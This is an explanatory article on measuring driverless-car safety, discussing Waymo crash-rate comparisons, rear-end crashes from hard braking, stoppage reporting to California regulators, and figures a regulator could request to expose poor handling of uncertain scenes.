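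Waymo's researchers have published the best-known comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. They count all crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, whoever was at fault, divide by the miles driven, and compare the result with human crash rates in the same cities. They adjust the human rates for crashes not reported to the police and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, they estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance, and 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

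The adjustments can be disputed, but they are unlikely to reverse such a large difference. Suppose researchers assume that a third of human injury crashes go unreported, and find that a fleet has 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If every human crash had been reported, the reduction would still be 70 percent.

A more serious objection concerns which human drivers the system is compared with. An average rate includes drunk, tired and inexperienced drivers, while the new UN regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Koopman raised a similar objection to Waymo's model of the Santa Monica collision.

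Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at this scale. Consumer Watchdog quotes a RAND Corporation report that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it does better. At 4 million miles a week, that would take Waymo more than a year, and its software would change many times in that period.

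#### Who hit whom

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* independently examined Waymo's crash reports. Another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind in 48 crashes, more than half of those in the analysis. Half of the 48 happened while the Waymo car was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so they are hard to blame on its policy. In another 13 the Waymo car was moving, and in six it was giving way to somebody.

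For those 19, it matters whether the Waymo car braked for a good reason. A driver who follows too closely may be legally at fault, but a car that often brakes unnecessarily will cause more rear-end crashes. NHTSA investigated Cruise after its cars' hard braking led to several such crashes, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Analysts who count only the crashes that were the robotaxi's fault can therefore miss the harm caused by a policy that stops too readily.

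#### Safer on average, worse in rare scenes

A fleet can have a much lower crash rate than human drivers and still handle some scenes badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has 0.6. Counting only crashes in lanes closed for roadworks, the rates over the same miles are 0.005 for human drivers and 0.05 for the fleet. The fleet has ten times the human rate of roadworks crashes, but its overall rate is still 80 percent lower. Eliminating its roadworks crashes would only lower its overall rate from 0.6 to 0.55.

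The overall reduction is still worth having because fewer people are hurt. But the benefits go mainly to people on ordinary streets, while road workers face more danger than before. The company should correct that fault if it can, even though the fleet average has improved.

### Recalls, complaints and stopped cars

Recalls can reveal a fault before it injures anyone. Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes each identified a type of scene that its cars handled badly. Few of the published incidents involved a collision, so an injury rate would have missed almost all of them. But the number of recalls is a poor way to rate a company. A company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly will have more recalls than one that doesn't, and a software recall often covers the whole fleet even when the fault is rare.

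Police and fire departments record obstructions that never become crashes. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that San Francisco's transport and fire officials documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and impeded traffic in the months before Waymo's commercial approval in August 2023. In a January 2023 letter, the county transportation authority described stops that lasted from minutes to hours. It thought the recorded cases were probably a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a stopped car. These records are good evidence that a problem exists, but they don't reliably measure how often it occurs.

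The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, can collect more complete figures. A CPUC decision describes stoppage events as situations in which the cars "have stopped and are not moving when they should be". This includes cars waiting for an answer, which the DMV's definition may exclude.

Stoppage counts should be compared relative to how much the cars drove. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, which compiles companies' filings, lists 935 stoppages over 50,433 trips for Zoox's driverless cars in the second quarter of 2026, and 671 over 771 trips for its cars with a driver. That is about 2 stoppages per 100 driverless trips and 87 per 100 trips with a driver. A driver's presence is unlikely to make a car stop more than 40 times as often. The cars with drivers may have done most of their driving without passengers, so stoppages per mile would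 be a fairer measure.

Small changes can also be due to chance. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* gives Waymo's collision rate in the last quarter of 2025 as 7.1 per 100,000 trips, up 0.9 from the previous quarter, while complaints fell from 15 to 13. That rate amounts to roughly 260 collisions in about 3.7 million trips. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, a difference of at least 0.9 would appear about one time in six.

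The public doesn't get all of this information. Waymo first claimed its stoppage data from the blackout was confidential, then released it voluntarily, but kept its claim that the data in its quarterly reports is confidential. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, wants companies to give local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages on request. That is a modest demand, since a city needs to know where cars stop to plan ambulance routes around them.

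### Figures that would expose a poor policy

A regulator that wants to judge how a fleet handles uncertainty could ask for these figures:

| Figure | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of closed lanes entered and stopped school buses passed, counted separately | The car proceeds when it should stop |
| Stops of two minutes or more in a lane per 100,000 miles, with their durations | The car stops needlessly or can't get going again |
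| Waiting times for human answers in the busiest hour of the quarter | The car relies on help that may come too late |
| Share of human answers that turn out to be wrong | The company trusts its staff too much |
| Hard braking for no recognized object, on all roads | The car raises false alarms |
| Speed past parked vehicles near schools at drop-off time | The car allows too little for hidden children |

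The first two measures should appear together, because a company can improve either by making the other worse. The busiest hour matters because averages hide surges. The 1,593 stops during the blackout would average between four and five a day over a year, which a large city might hardly notice.

The company could estimate how often agents answer wrongly by checking a random sample of their answers against what the car recorded afterwards. A second agent looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake, but the car often gets a clearer view seconds later. If 20 of 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 1 and 3 percent.

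The hardest figure to obtain is the number of closed lanes and stopped buses that the cars encountered. A car that doesn't recognise a closure won't record it as one, so a company that relies on its cars' own labels will leave out the worst failures. Regulators could instead compare the cars' routes with highway agencies' records of closures, school buses' records of when their stop arms were out, and fire departments' dispatch logs. These records have gaps too, but they don't depend on the perception system that regulators are judging.
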